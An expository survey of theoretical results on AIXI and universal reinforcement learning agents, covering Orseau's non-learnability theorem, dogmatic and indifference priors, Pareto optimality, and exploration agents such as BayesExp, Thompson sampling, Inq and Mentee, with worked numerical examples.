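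The conjecture concerned asymptotic optimality. This is defined by the gap between the value of the agent's policy from the current step onwards and the best value that any policy could still reach, given the history so far. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time goes to zero. AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. Both definitions ignore past losses, so an agent that took the wrong first action in "HeavenHell" meets them, because no policy could do any better from where it now is. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes asymptotic optimality as a much weaker result than a regret bound, which compares the agent with what was possible from the beginning.

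### A better option that appears too late

The same paper gives an example of a Bayesian agent that explores at first and then stops. The example uses explicit weights and a discount factor of 0.9. In a version of it, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while a second action gives 0 before some step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns a weight of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the second action never gives a reward, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, ....

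At step 0, the second action is worth trying because it has a 1/4 probability of giving a reward immediately. Trying it once and then keeping to the better action has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action. But suppose the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward. That rules out every starting step up to 100, and the chance that the second action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another trial would reduce the value by about 0.05, while the expected gain is below 0.005, so the agent keeps to the safe action forever. If the second action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent gets half the reward it could have had from then on.

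AIXI's mixture is far richer, but one can build an environment that has the same effect on it. This environment, μ₁, is a room with two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.5. The right button sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and leads back to the room. A corridor entered at step t is so long that, when the agent returns, at most a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remaining at step t is left. The weight of μ₁ in AIXI's mixture is w.

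If AIXI acts in μ₁, it enters the corridor only a finite number of times. Since μ₁ is deterministic and is the true environment, no observation lowers its weight, so pressing the left button forever always has an expected value of at least w/2. AIXI presses the right button only if it expects at least that much from doing so. If the corridor is as μ₁ predicts, the trip is worth at most 1/t, so the mixture must give a probability of at least w/2 − 1/t to something else happening. The corridor is always as μ₁ predicts, so once t exceeds 4/w, each trip adds at least w/4 to the mixture's log loss (in natural logarithms). Dominance limits the total loss to ln(1/w). If w is 1/1024, for example, AIXI makes at most about 28,000 trips after step 4,096.

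Let t₀ be a step after the last trip has ended, and let μ₂ be an environment identical to μ₁ up to t₀. From t₀ onwards, pressing the right button in μ₂ gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one. Until AIXI presses the button, it sees the same things it would see in μ₁, so it never presses it. It collects 0.5 per step forever, although a single press at any time after t₀ would double its reward from then on. The environment μ₂ is computable because t₀ is a fixed number, which a program can contain even if nobody knows how to calculate it.

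The better option stays open at every step after t₀, so there is no trap here, unlike in "HeavenHell". The proof assumes that the agent lives forever with a finite total discount weight, because otherwise no corridor would be long enough. It also assumes that the discount function is computable, so that the environment can compute how long each corridor should be. Orseau's second paper on the subject includes this condition in its title, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

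A growing horizon solved the problem in the simple bandit because a trial meant giving up only one reward, but in the room with two buttons, a trial takes up nearly the whole horizon, however long that is. At step 1,000, the corridor lasts 688 steps for an agent with discount weights of 0.99^t and about a million steps for one with weights of 1/t².

John Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), states the theorem for every Bayes-optimal policy over a class that contains all computable environments. Changing the prior's weights therefore doesn't prevent the failure, although it may change which environment causes it.

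In a 2013 abstract, Orseau calls AIXI's behaviour "still the most rational one", even though it is suboptimal in this sense. That is right if one judges the agent by its own prior, so the claim is reassuring only to the extent that the prior deserves trust.

### A prior that punishes every deviation

Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an agent that trusts its prior can act very badly, because for any computable policy π, however foolish, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow it. Orseau's argument instead takes a prior as given and finds an environment where the agent fails.

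Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture. Define an environment ν that gives the same percepts as ξ, with the same probabilities, for as long as the agent's actions agree with π. After the first action that differs from π, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. A program can approximate ν from below because it can do so for ξ and can compute π, so ν is already one of AIXI's hypotheses. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

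ξ′ = ½·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

Every hypothesis keeps a positive weight in ξ′, so ξ′ is still universal. Leike and Hutter call its prior the dogmatic prior because the threat of hell keeps the agent following π as if it were a rigid ideology.

Suppose that the agent has followed π so far, producing the history h. On this history ν and ξ have given every percept the same probability, so ν(h) = ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the current weight of ν is

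½·ν(h)/ξ′(h) = 1/(1 + ε),

and ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε). Neither weight depends on h. However long the agent follows π, nothing it observes can count against ν, since the two components disagree only about actions it has not taken.

Now compare the agent's options. If it continues with π, both components predict the same rewards, so the value is V(π, ξ | h). If it deviates, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so the value is at most

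(1/(1 + ε))·0 + (ε/(1 + ε))·1 = ε/(1 + ε) < ε.

Following π is therefore the only optimal action as long as its expected average future reward under ξ is above ε. With ε = 0.01, the weight of ν is about 0.990, and deviating from π has an expected average reward of at most about 0.0099. An agent that expects an average reward of 0.02 from π will keep following it, even if every environment in ξ gives a reward of 1 for doing something else.

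In terms of programs, the prior comes from a universal machine that can run ordinary programs only after a header. A header of ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ bits is long enough. For ε = 0.01, this is 7 bits, which leaves ordinary programs with 1/128 of the total weight, or about 0.008. This change of machine hardly affects a predictor, because it raises the bound on total log loss by 7 bits and the bound on mistakes about a deterministic source by 7. However, it can determine an agent's actions for the rest of its life.

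Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), makes the trick work without treating the whole mixture as a single environment. Each environment in the class gets a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and sends the agent to hell if it deviates. The new prior gives each twin much more weight than its original. As long as the agent follows π, an environment and its twin assign the same probability to everything the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights never changes.

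### What the dogmatic agent does

Like any AIXI agent, a dogmatic agent still learns the true value of its own policy. It is wrong only about the reward it would get by acting differently.

Leike and Hutter apply this result to familiar kinds of tasks. In a sequence prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit, let π be a policy that gets every third bit right. Its average reward is 1/3, far above ε, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI predicting only a third of the bits correctly. Random guessing would get half of them right. In a bandit problem, AIXI can get stuck on any arm with a positive expected reward. In a Markov decision process, it can repeat any loop that gives some reward forever. AIXI is therefore not guaranteed to succeed even at bandits without further assumptions about the universal machine.

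Other Bayesian agents have the same weakness if their prior weights can be arbitrary. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem implies that ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon are an exception, and so is sequence prediction with a horizon of one step.

The guarantee that AIXI follows π seems to stop holding once π's expected future reward falls low enough. Discounting can postpone this until it hardly matters. With weights of 0.99^t, the rewards after the first 459 steps make up less than 1 per cent of the total. There are finitely many histories of up to 459 steps, and π has a positive expected reward under ξ after each of them, so ε can be set below the smallest of these expected rewards. AIXI then copies π for all 459 steps, and its value from the start differs from π's by less than 0.01 in every environment, including uncomputable ones. The ε required may be far smaller than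 0.01, so the header may need many more than 7 bits.

The result is even stronger for an agent with a finite lifetime. For any policy, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's unique choice is to follow that policy, for all the histories that the policy can produce within that lifetime.

These results undermine the intelligence score Υ, which averages a policy's value over all environments using a universal prior. The lowest possible score belongs to an agent that minimises expected reward under ξ, which Leike and Hutter call AIXI's twin sister. A computable policy π can score arbitrarily close to that minimum. If AIXI is given the dogmatic prior that matches π, it scores almost as badly when Υ is computed with ξ, although it would get the highest possible score under its own prior.

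One can also keep the agent fixed and change the prior used to score it. Suppose this prior gives weight 1 − ε to an environment that pays reward 0 forever if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and reward 1 forever if it starts with any other. AIXI then scores at most ε, while a policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. The same construction works against any deterministic policy, so the result is more about the score than about AIXI. Likewise, for every computable policy, even one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which it gets nearly the highest score.

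### A prior under which all actions are equal

Leike and Hutter's other bad prior, the indifference prior, leaves the agent with no preferences. It applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new universal machine reads m extra bits at the start of every program, one for each step. If the bit for step k is 1, the machine swaps the agent's k-th action for the other one before passing it to an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it passes the action on unchanged.

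Under the universal prior, each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1. So whether the agent chooses 0 or 1 at step k, the ordinary machine receives each action with probability one half. The agent can't learn to control which action the machine receives, because the bit for each step is independent of all the earlier ones. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and is optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. With more than two actions, the machine shifts the agent's choice cyclically by a random amount.

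This prior is less troubling than the dogmatic one. Every program for its machine is more than m bits long, and if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the agent's later actions matter again. The dogmatic prior needs no such long programs and can hold an agent to a particular policy indefinitely. Long programs cause a similar problem in prediction. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, the bound on mistakes does not rule out an error at each of the first m steps.

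### Why every policy is Pareto-optimal

Unlike the intelligence score, Pareto optimality doesn't depend on weights, but it can't distinguish AIXI from other policies. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including AIXI under any universal prior.

Suppose that some policy π were not Pareto-optimal. A rival policy would then do at least as well as π in every environment and strictly better in at least one. The two policies must therefore differ. Take a shortest history h′ that both could produce and after which they choose different actions, with some discount weight still to come. Now define a "buddy" environment for π, which works as follows:

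- It gives the percepts in h′ until the policies are about to part.
- If the agent then takes π's action, it pays a reward of 1 forever.
- If the agent takes any other action, it pays 0 forever.

Both policies earn the same rewards during h′, but afterwards π gets full reward and the rival gets none. The rival therefore does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it does at least as well in every environment. The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only needs to contain a finite history and one action.

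The earlier example with a safe and a risky action shows that whether one policy is better than another can depend on which environments are in the class. When the class contained only the generous and the barren environment, "risky twice" was worse than the policy that repeated the risky action only if it had produced a reward. Now suppose the class also includes an environment where the first risky action gives no reward, a second gives a reward of 1, and switching to the safe action gives none. "Risky twice" earns 1 there and the other policy earns 0, so the other policy no longer does at least as well in every environment.

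Buddy environments need only a finite number of internal states, so Pareto optimality is also trivial in much smaller classes of environments. Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality property of AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine. They regard AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence but say it may still serve as a gold standard.

### How contrived are these priors?

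Someone could object that nobody would choose a universal machine with a threat of hell built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes them so. One proposal requires that the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine can imitate each other using short headers, so that no strange hypothesis has a much shorter program on one machine than on the other. Leike and Hutter give these upper bounds on the header lengths, where U is the ordinary machine.

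| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |

For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the indifference prior needs up to 1,000 extra bits (last column), so a limit on header length could exclude it. But the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 needs only 7, and the other header is also short if π is a simple rule such as "always do nothing". A limit strict enough to exclude every harmful dogma would leave very little choice of machine and make everything depend on the reference machine, which somebody would still have to choose.

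The constructions also exaggerate the weight of the hell twins, but this weight is positive under every universal prior if the original environments and π are computable, because the twins are then computable too. With weights of 2^−K, a twin's program only needs to be longer than the original's by a description of π and a few instructions. Twins that reward deviation with heaven are about as easy to describe. Whether the agent deviates from π depends on how all these weights balance, and nobody has shown that they balance sensibly on an ordinary machine.

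Orseau's theorem holds for every choice of weights, so it does not depend on a contrived prior. Its weak point is the environment, which changes at t₀, just after this particular agent has stopped exploring, and t₀ may be enormous. The two results therefore leave open an important case, that of an agent with a reasonable machine in a reasonably simple environment.

Participants in the 2015 forum discussion of Stuart Armstrong's post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* argued over this case. One suggested that using an everyday programming language such as C++ should avoid the problem, but admitted that nobody knew. Another thought the problem would arise only with a language designed to cause it, and someone replied that a shared instinct is not a proof. Participants also said that any complexity-based prior is good enough for a passive reasoner, which only predicts, but that the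 choice of prior matters for an agent.

### Escaping the dogma

The dogmatic agent does stop following π if π's prospects become bad enough. The expected value of deviating is ε/(1 + ε) times the expected value under ξ of the best alternative. If that alternative has an expected value of 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the agent will deviate once it expects less than about 0.005 from π, despite a 99 per cent chance of hell.

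One participant in the discussion imagined an agent whose dogma is to keep printing "I am stupid". Its owners could try to cure it by withholding all reward. The participant pointed out that if the threshold ε is small enough, they may never do this consistently enough, because a stray reward caused by a cosmic ray could keep the agent's expected reward above ε.

Another participant proposed a phase of pure learning, in which a human operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try many different actions while it updates its weights as usual. One forced deviation is enough to correct the prior ξ′ defined above, because once any reward follows, ν has made a false prediction and its weight drops to zero. The participant expected that a sufficiently long learning phase would bring all universal priors to the same result, though an absurd prior might need an extremely long one.

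It is hard to know when the agent has learned enough. A hypothesis that sends the agent to hell only for deviations after training ends makes the same predictions during training as a harmless one, so training can't rule it out. One critic asked about an agent that gives a large weight to a world just like ours except that many good things happen if someone blows up the sun, a hypothesis that no safe training exercise could refute.

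The critic then argued that an agent with a good prior will explore sensibly without being forced to, while a bad prior may contain dangers that the training doesn't reach. A learning phase would help if any priors between these extremes reliably become good after limited training, but the critic knew of no proposal for one. The defender replied that even with the right formula for a prior, a real machine could not work out all its consequences at once, so it would begin with something cruder and still have to learn.

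A related exchange concerned whether one could fix a minimum rate of exploration for all agents. Suppose that two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far, and that the only experiment to distinguish them would destroy the universe if one of them is true. Whether to run it surely depends on how probable the dangerous theory is. This supports Orseau's view that an agent that refuses to experiment may be rational, and it gives reason for caution about the agents with added exploration researchers have since designed. Another participant said that a prior of this kind would keep a person from trying suicide, but also from abandoning a religion or breaking any other frightening taboo.

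### Simulations in small mazes

The theorems do not show how soon an agent might stop exploring in practice. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran simplified versions of AIXI and several related agents in small mazes. They knew of no previous substantial experiments on AIXI apart from one implementation.

Most of the mazes were grids of 10 by 10 tiles, with walls and a single reward dispenser. At each step, the agent could move in one of four directions or stand still, and it saw only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls. It lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The dispenser looked like any other tile, but gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spent on it. The best plan was to find the dispenser and stay there, for an average of 75 points a step.

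No real computer can run a universal mixture. Even a list of all 6-by-6 grids with two kinds of tile would have about 70 billion entries. Aslanides and colleagues therefore gave the agent one of two much smaller sets of hypotheses. In the narrower set, the agent knows the maze and is unsure only where the dispenser is, so there are at most 100 equally weighted hypotheses. In the broader set, it is also unsure about the walls, the number of dispensers and how often each one gives a reward. They averaged the results over 50 runs for each agent, with a discount factor of 0.99.

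With either set, the agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. On average, it explored significantly more of the maze with the broader set, and Aslanides and colleagues report that it also performed significantly better. This is because under the narrower set, a single reward identifies the dispenser with certainty, so the agent rightly stays there. Under the broader set, there might be a better dispenser elsewhere, so the agent may leave one it has found to keep looking. It may also stop too early. In a 20-by-20 maze, the agent explored much of the grid, then settled for an inferior dispenser in the lower part without finding the better one in the upper centre.

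Another comparison shows how much a prior can help when it happens to suit the maze. The researchers also tested an agent that always acts on the simplest hypothesis it has not yet ruled out. The hypotheses in the narrower set have nearly identical programs, so the researchers ranked them by the dispenser's position instead, row by row from the agent's starting corner. In mazes where the dispenser always pays, this agent clearly outperformed the one with equal weights, which tended to go deep into the maze before checking the nearer tiles. If the ranking had started from the opposite corner, the agent would have gone to the far end first.

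These runs add to the theorems by showing a Bayesian agent giving up on a better option under a fairly ordinary prior, without the threat of hell or an environment designed around its habits. But we can't infer from them when AIXI itself would stop exploring, because the simulated agent plans by sampling 600 possible futures, each only six steps long. With a discount factor of 0.99, those six steps carry about 6 per cent of the total weight, so the agent ignores nearly all the reward that a distant dispenser could bring. Aslanides and colleagues acknowledge that limits on planning make such agents short-sighted and their policies often suboptimal. An agent that planned hundreds of steps ahead with the same prior might have gone on to search the upper half of the maze.

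## Adding exploration and what it costs (2011 to 2026)

An agent with a universal prior can stop exploring too soon because it uses the prior to decide whether another experiment is worthwhile. Since 2011, researchers have designed agents that still forecast with a universal mixture but explore according to a separate rule. Several of these agents provably learn to act as well as their position allows in every computable environment, which AIXI does not. The proofs don't count what the agents lose while exploring, and in a dangerous environment they can lose everything.

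The theorems use three versions of asymptotic optimality. The strong version requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value still available to go to zero with probability one, and the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time. Optimality in mean requires the expected gap at step t to go to zero as t grows, and it neither implies the weak version nor follows from it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) compares the mistakes that weak optimality and optimality in mean allow. A weakly optimal agent may keep making mistakes forever if they take up a share of its time that shrinks to zero, while an agent that is optimal in mean may do so if their probability shrinks to zero.

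### Why exploration has to be random

Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that, if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Their proof starts with an environment where "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually keep its value close to 0.5, so it cannot keep making runs of "down" that cover a quarter of the remaining discount weight. Its value at the start of such a run is at most 0.375. With weights of 0.99^t, the run lasts 29 steps.

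So there is a step T after which the agent never makes such a run again. Now change the environment so that, after T, a run of that length unlocks a reward of 1 for every later "down". The agent gets the same rewards as before, behaves the same way and never unlocks the new reward. Its value stays at or below 0.5, while choosing "down" from now on is worth at least 0.75. The argument resembles Orseau's proof about AIXI, but it applies to every deterministic policy, Bayesian or not.

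An agent that randomizes can let its probability of exploring at step n fall towards zero, for example as 1/n, and still explore infinitely often. Lattimore and Hutter built a weakly optimal agent this way. It acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits its history, and at step n it starts a burst of about log n random actions with probability 1/n. The agent explores for only about 100 of its first million steps, and with geometric discounting it is weakly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. But its bursts become long enough to open a 29-step lock only after more than a trillion steps, and even then a burst is very unlikely to contain the right actions.

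The same paper also shows that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because a computable environment can simulate the policy and reward every action except the one the policy chooses. Lattimore and Hutter argue that such an environment is about as complex as the policy itself, and that the world does not usually seem so hostile.

The other result is that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal for the discount weights 1/(t(t + 1)), which give an agent a horizon roughly as long as its past. Although a growing horizon helped the simple bandit agent, it does harm here. To rule out a lock on the scale of its horizon, an agent of age t has to explore for another t steps, which is half of all the steps it has taken by the time it finishes. If it keeps doing this, its average value never reaches the optimum, but if it stops, it may miss the lock.

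### BayesExp explores when it expects to learn

Random actions are an inefficient way to experiment, and single random steps may miss something important. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers an environment that reveals some of its behaviour only at increasingly widely spaced steps. If these are steps 2, 4, 8, ..., an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t will, on average, explore at only one of them in its lifetime.

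BayesExp, from Tor Lattimore's 2013 thesis, explores according to how much it expects to learn. If new observations h′ change the hypotheses' weights, the information gained is

IG(h′ | h) = Σ w(ν | hh′)·log₂(w(ν | hh′)/w(ν | h)).

As *AIXIjs* describes the rule, the agent computes both its Bayes-optimal policy and the policy with the highest expected information gain. If that gain exceeds a threshold ε_t, which falls towards zero over time, the agent follows the more informative policy for one effective horizon. Otherwise, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected reward.

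In the earlier bandit example, the second arm either always pays 1, with probability 0.05, or always pays 0. The first pull of that arm yields 4.32 bits of information if the arm is good and 0.07 bits if it is bad, or 0.286 bits on average. Pulling the first arm teaches the agent nothing, so this expected gain stays at 0.286 bits, and BayesExp tries the second arm once its threshold falls below that value. The agent then explores for a whole horizon, although the first pull shows whether the arm is good. With a discount factor of 0.9, the horizon is 44 steps if the agent ignores the last 1 per cent of the discount weight.

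BayesExp explores less and less often because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount of information to gain. If the entropy is 100 bits, the agent expects at most 1,000 bursts of exploration worth 0.1 bits or more. In an environment with prior weight 1/1024, the expected number could be up to about a million. Between bursts, the agent's forecasts are nearly right for every course of action within its horizon, so the action that looks best is nearly the best. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

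### Thompson sampling acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis

William Thompson proposed a simpler rule for bandits in 1933. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. In the same bandit, each draw has a 5 per cent chance of picking the hypothesis that the second arm is good. With horizons of 44 steps, the agent first tries that arm after about 840 steps on average.

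Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The true environment's weight does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns how much reward the best policy for that environment earns. According to the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent discovers that a hypothesis predicts too much reward when it draws that hypothesis and acts on it, and it gets evidence against a hypothesis that predicts too little when it earns more than predicted.

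The theorem puts no condition on how fast the horizon grows. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it as weakly optimal in later papers, but they cite the 2016 work, whose theorem is about optimality in mean.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it follows each hypothesis it draws for too long. Suppose a detour might at some point start leading to a better reward, but never does. The agent keeps drawing hypotheses in which the detour has just started leading to the better reward. After its first wasted step it could turn back, but it continues with the plan for the hypothesis it drew. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the optimum, and this happens infinitely often.

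Exploration can also lose a lot of reward by the agent's own standards. Leike and colleagues imagine a bandit with one arm that pays slightly less than 1, say 0.999, and 1,000 others, of which exactly one pays 1 and the rest pay 0. A sufficiently impatient Bayesian keeps choosing the 0.999 arm and, over 1,000 steps, loses 1 unit of reward compared with an agent that knows the best arm. Thompson sampling tries the other arms to find the one that pays 1 and loses about 500 units over the same period.

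### How both agents escape the dogmatic prior

A dogmatic prior keeps AIXI following a policy π by giving most of its weight to an environment in which any deviation leads to hell. If ε is 0.01, that environment keeps 99 per cent of the weight for as long as AIXI follows π, so the expected reward of deviating stays too low for AIXI to try it.

A Thompson sampler acts on one sampled hypothesis at a time instead of averaging them all. Each draw has about a 1 in 101 chance of picking a hypothesis without the threat, and the agent then acts as if hell did not exist. If that hypothesis recommends something other than π, the agent deviates, and the first positive reward that follows refutes the threat. Reaching such a draw takes about 46,000 steps on average if each draw lasts 459 steps, which covers 99 per cent of the discount weight when the discount factor is 0.99.

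BayesExp deviates because obeying never reveals whether deviating leads to hell. If one observation would settle this, a deviation has an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. Obeying does not reduce this gain, and the threshold for exploring keeps falling, so the agent must eventually deviate. Leike and colleagues present Thompson sampling as a remedy for the harm a bad prior can do to a Bayesian agent.

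The remedy may be extremely slow. If ε is 2^−100, the Thompson sampler needs about 10^30 draws on average before it disobeys, and BayesExp must wait until its threshold is correspondingly small. Leike and colleagues state no rate of convergence and consider concrete rates probably impossible for such large classes. Both agents must also be able to survive the test, because if hell is real, disobeying to test for it traps them there forever.

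### Inq and strong optimality

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that a randomizing agent can meet the strong standard. Their agent, Inq (for "inquisitive"), considers expeditions of every length m, each planned to yield as much information as possible. At each step, it may start an expedition or take the next action of one that it could have started earlier. The probability of choosing a given expedition is

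min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η·(expected information gain)},

where η is a constant. With the remaining probability, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Unlike BayesExp and Thompson sampling, Inq never commits to finishing an exploration it has started. To complete an m-step expedition deliberately, it has to choose that expedition at m separate steps. This keeps its value from dropping sharply each time it begins an expedition, but makes long expeditions extremely rare. The probability that it deliberately completes a particular expedition is at most 1 in 46,656 for three steps and at most about 1 in 10^30 for ten. It may also take the same actions as a result of other choices.

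The proof again relies on there being only a finite amount of information to gain. If Inq's probability of exploring stayed above some positive level infinitely often, it would complete enough informative expeditions to gain more information than its prior contains. The probability of exploring therefore goes to zero, as does the information that any expedition could offer, and Inq's forecasts become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of steps. Cohen and colleagues use weights that shrink slightly faster than 2^−K to keep the prior's entropy finite. They also require a bounded horizon, as under geometric discounting. They suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. No computable policy can be strongly optimal in all these environments, even if it randomizes.

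*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that applies universal induction directly to action values, meaning forecasts of the reward that will follow an action. AIXI and the agents above instead maintain models of the environment. If the truth is among its hypotheses, AIQI is strongly optimal to within a margin ε. The same proof techniques show that Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, is asymptotically ε-optimal, without the special assumptions of an earlier proof.

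*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) proposes empowerment, roughly the agent's influence over what it will observe, as a different motive for exploration in Self-AIXI. The paper claims that this exploration does not compromise eventual performance, because the agent comes to reproduce AIXI's policy. It also claims that AIXI can in theory match any policy in all computable environments, given enough time. Orseau's theorem contradicts this second claim, so an agent that converges to AIXI's policy may also leave a better option untried, as AIXI does.

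### What happens to an agent that tries everything

As the "HeavenHell" example showed, an agent stuck in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to investigate every trap, in case it contains hidden treasure.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter turn this observation into a theorem. They first show that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If the agent follows some course only n times in such a situation, there is another computable environment that matches the true one until the next attempt, but gives maximal reward forever after it. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it would never make that attempt in the other environment either, and would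 not be optimal there.

This step needs the No Heaven Assumption, which says that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1. An agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has little to gain from exploring, though Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything anyway.

Suppose that a situation keeps recurring in which some course of action destroys the agent with at least a fixed probability. The agent will try that action repeatedly. If the probability is 0.001, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is less than 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The theorem therefore states that, with probability one, the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction. The same holds for weakly optimal agents when the danger remains available during a positive fraction of all steps.

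"Incapacitated" is a strong word for some of the cases it covers. For example, it applies to an agent that permanently fences off the only cliff, because that agent can no longer destroy itself. The paper justifies the word on the grounds that, in the real world, an agent with no means of destroying itself could do very little, since even a pen can be dangerous. The theorem also requires the risk per attempt to stay above a fixed level. If successive attempts became safe quickly enough, the agent could keep trying forever and survive.

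The result applies to any event, good or bad, that the agent has repeated opportunities to cause, not only to destruction. According to the paper, this makes AIXI's decision to stop exploring look reasonable. One author wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

AIQI's margin alone does not remove the problem. If an agent has the ε version of the guarantee in every computable environment, the same proof applies whenever its value stays more than ε below the maximum.

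### A lever that works once

A small example shows how the two standards differ. An agent can collect a safe reward of 0.5 at every step, or pull a lever that it can use only once. With probability p, the lever gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gives 0 forever.

Pulling the lever is worth p and the safe reward is worth 0.5, whatever the discount function. Waiting reveals nothing about the lever. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls it immediately if p is above 0.5 and never if p is below 0.5. An agent with forced exploration eventually pulls it in either case. If p is 0.2, a Thompson sampler has about a 99 per cent chance of pulling it within 20 draws. BayesExp pulls it once its threshold falls below 0.72 bits.

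| Agent, with p = 0.2 | Long-run reward if the lever is good | Long-run reward if it is bad | Average | Asymptotically optimal in both cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Forced exploration | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Knows the lever | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |

The explorer ends up with nothing four times in five but still satisfies the definition, because no policy could do better after a bad pull. The Bayesian fails the definition because, if the lever is good, it never takes a reward of 1 that remains available forever. Compared with an agent that knows whether the lever is good, the Bayesian loses an average of 0.1 per step and the explorer loses 0.4.

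This comparison assumes that the probability p is correct. If a dogmatic prior set p at 0.2 and the lever is actually harmless and valuable, the cautious Bayesian misses out on half the available reward. Forced exploration protects an agent whose prior is too pessimistic, but exposes it to harm when the prior is right about the danger.

### When mistakes become cheap to undo

Leike and colleagues identify a condition under which an asymptotically optimal agent also does well by the stricter standard of regret measured from the start. An environment μ is recoverable if

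sup_π |E[V*(μ | h_t) under the best policy] − E[V*(μ | h_t) under π]| → 0 as t → ∞,

where h_t is the history before step t. In words, even someone who has followed the worst possible policy until step t can switch to the best one and lose almost nothing from then on. The bad lever violates this condition, because after a pull the best available value is 0 instead of 0.5.

In a recoverable environment, any agent that is optimal in mean has an average regret per step that goes to zero, as long as its discount weights are positive and decreasing and its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so the result applies to it. Without the condition on the horizon, an agent might repeatedly spend a fixed fraction of its life on experiments.

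The discount function also affects which environments count as recoverable. Suppose it always takes ten steps to get back to a good position after a mistake. With weights of 0.99^t, those ten steps always account for 9.6 per cent of the remaining weight, so the loss from a mistake never shrinks to zero. With weights of e^(−√t)/√t, their share falls to about 4.9 per cent at step 10,000 and 0.5 per cent at step one million. The theorem would apply under geometric discounting only if the environment allowed ever faster recovery.

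Conversely, low regret does not imply asymptotic optimality. A bandit agent that pulls a worthless arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so just 20 times in its first million steps. But with geometric discounting, its value falls short of the optimum by a fixed amount each time, so it is not strongly optimal.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

If the environment contains traps, an agent can let someone else explore for it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose such an agent, Mentee, alongside their theorem on destruction. When Mentee chooses its own actions, it maximises expected reward under its mixture. To explore, it lets a mentor, who may be human, choose the action. It is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more about the environment and the mentor's policy from watching.

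With a bounded horizon, Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. It may do better, since it can combine what it has learned in ways the mentor has not. But it is not guaranteed to find the best policy. In the lever problem, if p is 0.2 and the mentor never pulls, Mentee never pulls either, even if the lever is good. The safety guarantee also covers only Mentee's exploration, which is as safe as the mentor. Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it has generalised badly from what it has seen.

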